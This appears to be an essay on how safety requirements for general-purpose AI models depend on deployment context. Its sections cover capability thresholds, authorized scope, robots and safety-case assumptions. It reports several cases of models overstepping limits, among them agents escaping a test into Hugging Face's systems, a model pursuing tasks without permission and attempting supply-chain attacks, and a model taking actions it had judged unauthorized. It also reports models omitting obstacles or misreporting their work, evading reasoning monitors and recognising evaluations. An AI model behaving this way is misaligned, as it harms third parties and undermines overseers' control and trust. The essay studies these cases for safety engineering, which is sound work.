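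Downstream and upstream work produce figures that are hard to compare. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, upstream tests showed jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules) succeeding in tens of per cent of attempts. They point out that how unsafe this is depends on the context of use. Suppose one attempt in five succeeds. If the 20 employees who use an internal tool make one attempt in ten years between them, they will succeed about once in 50 years, whereas a public chatbot that receives 1,000 attempts a day will be jailbroken about 200 times a day.

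A developer could try to imagine every context in advance, as car suppliers do when they develop a part for an unnamed vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. One manufacturer might put a motor on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, while another might drive only the rear wheels, with one or two motors. Analysing all the variants was more complex than analysing one design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

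One proposal is that upstream work should instead supply "deviation classes", general ways a model can depart from what people intend. Downstream engineers would then ask what each class could cause in their own system. Engineers already do something similar for chemical plants, going through each flow and asking what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, too large or of the wrong substance.

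OpenAI's tests provide a suitable example. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models, which reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This could be a deviation class, and three downstream teams might interpret it as follows. (The entries are illustrative.)

| System | Possible omission | Possible control |
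|---|---|---|
| Programming assistant | It reports a program as finished without mentioning a test that it could not run | A separate server runs every test and publishes the results |
| Hospital discharge letters | The letter does not mention that a blood result was unavailable | A conventional program adds a list of missing results to each letter |
| Voyage planning for ships | The route crosses an area for which no depth data had loaded | The chart software rejects routes through water of unknown depth |

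OpenAI could discover the weakness without knowing about blood tests or ships, and one report would be useful to all three teams, but none of them could copy another team's control. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative because engineers can define a deviation only when a system's task is narrow enough. A deviation described as "leaves out known obstacles" is still useful, but one described as "does something unhelpful" would not be.

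A proposed safety case connects the two kinds of work through four modules. The first uses evaluations and red teaming as evidence that the general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities are under control. The second covers a model trained or adapted for one purpose, for which the AMLAS method already gives guidance. The third covers the whole system, including hazards, backups and human oversight, and the fourth is an ethics module that justifies the balance of risks and benefits to the people affected. The general-purpose module can be written once and reused, but the other three can't be written without an application.

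### Is safety a property of the model?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most upstream work is misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningful only once a context is specified. They reach the same conclusion as the working group, but by considering misuse instead of service.

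Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may only say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful content is on the page, which the model never receives. A marketing department and a criminal can therefore send the model identical requests, and any rule inside the model has to treat them alike.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 10,000 requests for such emails come from criminals. A model that refuses every request stops 20 frauds but turns away 9,980 honest customers. A mail scanner, which can examine the link, might catch 19 of the 20 frauds and wrongly block about ten honest emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where the attacker uses its output.

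Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also limit their claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and several other kinds of failure. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes skill. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in work on the model.

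Changes in the technology have weakened the phishing example more than this reply did. In 2024, people mostly used these models to turn one text into another. Developers now sell them as agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that builds the fraudulent page, writes the email and sends it has the whole context and can refuse. A careful criminal can still divide the job among several sessions, so the argument still holds, but in fewer cases.

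Agents can also cause harm without any misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the agents were trying to complete their assignment. A mail scanner or its equivalent might have limited the damage, but why the agents tried to break in at all is partly a question about the model.

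### What a capability threshold presumes

Developers answer the claim that safety questions need a context with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, whoever buys it and wherever it is used. McDermid and colleagues describe an early version of Google DeepMind's framework, which defines these thresholds as levels at which models "may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation".

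OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", is a current example. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with suitable tools and access, discover previously unknown weaknesses and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without human direction. Most of the requirement template can be filled in from this description and the safeguards that OpenAI attaches to the level.

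| Blank | What the threshold supplies |
|---|---|
| Service | No service, but a harm: intrusion into other people's computer systems |
| Use environment | Many well-protected systems; a model that has the right tools and access |
| Classes of fault | A person who misuses the model, or a model that takes unauthorized actions during legitimate work |
| Acceptable frequency and severity | No figure; a model at this level requires stronger safeguards |

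The threshold therefore has a context, with a presumed victim and attacker. It can apply to every customer because most victims are outsiders. A power company's computers are equally exposed whether the attacker reached the model through a homework helper or a travel agency's chatbot. In Jackson's terms, the environment E is the world's computers, which all the applications share. Common security controls work across industries for much the same reason.

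This environment can change while the model stays the same. If software companies used such models to find and repair most of the flaws in their software, the same model might no longer be able to break into many well-protected systems and could fall below the threshold. If they left the flaws in place, a weaker model with better tools might exceed it. Whether a model meets even a capability threshold therefore depends partly on its surroundings, though these are much wider than one application.

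McDermid and colleagues add that a capability is neither a hazard nor a failure. A model that can obtain computers and run more copies of itself could use them to do harm, but also to search for signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats. When a model crosses a capability threshold, somebody has to take precautions, but crossing it does not establish how likely harm is in a given deployment.

OpenAI's precautions still depend on the application. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also meets the Critical level. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI limits versions with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of separately approved customers, and grants trusted access only for "the approved domain and use". A security firm testing its clients' networks and an attacker might type the same request, so OpenAI distinguishes them by checking who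 they are and what they do. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, although OpenAI's precautions were triggered by a measurement of the model.

Thresholds also cover only a few extreme harms. A model below every threshold can still recommend ten times the correct dose of insulin. A hospital that wants to use the model needs a separate argument about dosing, and the threshold results add almost nothing to it.

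### Acting only within the authorized scope

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests another rule that every application might share: a system acts only within the scope that somebody has authorized. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but abandoned the plan in September after internal tests. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less accurate than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

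The rule can be written without an application. Let A(d) be the set of actions that are authorized in deployment d. Then for every deployment d and every action x that the agent takes there,

x ∈ A(d)

Every developer could adopt this sentence unchanged, but nobody can test a system against it until someone has specified A(d). Suppose a user tells an agent to free up disk space, and it proposes to delete all pictures unopened for five years. On a private laptop, that is probably acceptable if the owner agrees. In an eye clinic, the pictures may be patient records that the clinic has to keep. In a factory, they might be the only evidence that a batch of parts was sound when it left the plant. The agent, instruction and action are the same in all three places, and only the scope differs.

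GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorization less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and more often in another, which shows how much the results depend on the setting. OpenAI designed the first test after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models in simulated cybersecurity tasks, also without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and counted how often they completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2 per cent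 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite order, although both measure obedience to the same rule. They differ in the task, the temptation and what the testers counted as a breach, so both results can be correct. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and AISI warned that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a simulation. A buyer could not infer an accounting agent's breach rate from either figure.

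A test that finds no breaches also sets only an upper limit on the breach rate. By the same arithmetic as for accident-free driving, 300 independent runs without a breach give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day could still exceed its authority nearly 100 times a day.

Part of the rule can be checked without much knowledge of the application. AISI found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or found no explicit prohibition. An inspector who reads such reasoning can record a violation without knowing whether the task concerned software, retinas or robot arms. The closest this rule comes to a universal requirement may therefore be "Do not take an action you have judged unauthorized".

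This narrower rule has two weaknesses. A model that never considers its authority cannot break it, so developers would also have to require the model to consider its authority. The rule also works only if the inspector can trust the recorded reasoning. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising that it is being evaluated.

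The scope may also not cover an action. A general rule could forbid by default any action not on the list. AISI told the model this in some tests, and it still attacked simulated targets. Even if a model always obeyed, somebody would have to answer its requests for permission. If an agent carries out 200 tasks a day with 40 steps each, and the list omits one step in 20, that makes 400 requests a day, which take six hours and 40 minutes at a minute each. A busy employee may start approving them without reading them.

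Jain described the balance between persistence and restraint as difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its limits. The right amount of persistence depends on the work. A programmer may want an agent that tries ten ways round an error message, while a bank would prefer one that stops at the first sign that it lacks permission to make a payment.

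OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, first cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Removing access enforces part of the scope from outside, however the model behaves. This suits training, but an agent bought to book flights needs internet access.

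### One robot for any building

Developers also use general-purpose models, often called "foundation models", to control robots. The owner gives an instruction in ordinary words, and the model chooses the robot's actions based on that instruction and images from the robot's cameras. Such a robot can move from a factory to a care home without new programming, so its maker may not know who will be near it.

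McDermid and colleagues compare the precautions for the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home, it may have to work very close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its contact force and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In the factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it on again from a safe distance.

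A maker can't avoid the choice by giving every robot the strictest limits of any setting, because a limit that reduces one risk can increase another. A weak grip protects a resident's forearm but may drop a pan of boiling water. Slow movement gives people time to step aside, but the robot takes longer to clear a fire exit. Even a command to stop has no single safe response. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, and what any robot must do after it stops depends on the task. A robot that is helping someone out of bed must keep supporting them, while one that has trapped someone's hand must let go.

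Tests of such robots have to assume a place too. Consider three possible items in a test of whether a robot recognises danger:

- It turns a pan handle away from the edge of the cooker, which assumes a home, probably with children.
- It does not pull a blanket that has caught on a drip line, which assumes a hospital.
- It does not restart a machine that carries a maintenance lock, which assumes a factory.

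A general score would combine all three. Suppose a robot passes 490 of 500 such items, or 98 per cent. If 40 of the items concern care homes and all ten failures are among them, the robot scores only 75 per cent for care homes. A factory owner could reasonably buy this robot, but a care home should not. The maker can therefore test the robot before finding a customer, as long as it publishes the results separately for each setting and names the settings it left out.

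The scope rule is also harder to apply to a robot. A computer can deny a software agent permission to open a file, but a robot can open any door that it is strong enough to push. If the care home limits the robot to the ground floor, the robot has to recognise the lift, and the home has to decide whether the robot may leave the floor to fetch help for a resident who has fallen. If the robot stays on the floor and does nothing, it provides a bad service even though it has followed the rule.

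### Assumptions that the buyer inherits

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to adopt the safety case, which by definition concerns a stated use in a stated environment. McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal with four kinds of argument for models whose use has not been decided. Each claim holds only if the buyer, or whoever builds a system from the model, maintains certain conditions.

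| Argument | The developer's claim | What has to remain true after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting | Nobody gives it tools or further training that create new abilities |
| Control | Existing measures prevent such outcomes | The measures stay switched on and suit the new use |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm, but reliably behaves as intended | The buyer's tasks resemble those in the developer's tests |
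| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The adviser does not share the model's blind spots |

McDermid and colleagues question how strong a claim of inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. They consider deference highly questionable because two models with the same training data may fail in the same way. They find more merit in the proposal that a red team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, so that a regulator can read both. A red team could look specifically for assumptions that buyers are likely to break.

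A further problem is that a company building a product on somebody else's model may not control the model's updates. It can assess one version thoroughly and find a different one in its product the next month. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify this problem and propose safety cases that developers revise continually as test results and monitoring data arrive, with an outside body to check them and a registry to store each version.

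Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes, and the model omits an important allergy from one summary in 2,000. In its safety case, the developer assumes that a clinician compares each summary with the notes. A clinician who does this would notice 95 per cent of the omissions. In 100,000 summaries a year, the model would make 50 such omissions, and the clinician would miss two or three.

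The software company that sells the product copies the assumption into its manual. The hospital buys the product to save reading time, and its clinicians stop opening the original notes, so all 50 omissions go unnoticed. The developer's argument remains valid because it was conditional on a check, and the manual is also accurate. The requirement fails because a statement about the environment has become false and nobody was responsible for checking it, much as with the delivery robot on the frosty pavement.

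Then the developer updates the model, and the rate of omissions rises to one in 500, or 200 a year. The hospital could detect this by testing each new version on summaries of its own patients' notes. In 6,000 summaries, it should expect three omissions from the old version and 12 from the new one. If it accepts any version with six or fewer omissions, it will wrongly reject one as good as the old version about 3 per cent of the time and wrongly accept one as bad as the new version about 5 per cent of the time. But if each summary takes two minutes to check, testing each update takes 200 hours of skilled work.

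Some rules would reduce this burden without naming an application. They could require the developer to announce updates, keep the previous version available while customers test, and publish every assumption in a form that a buyer can check. Hospitals could share their results through Lee and colleagues' registry. If 20 hospitals each checked 300 summaries, they would cover 6,000 patients, and each hospital would spend ten hours per update. A children's hospital would still need its own test if few of those patients were children.
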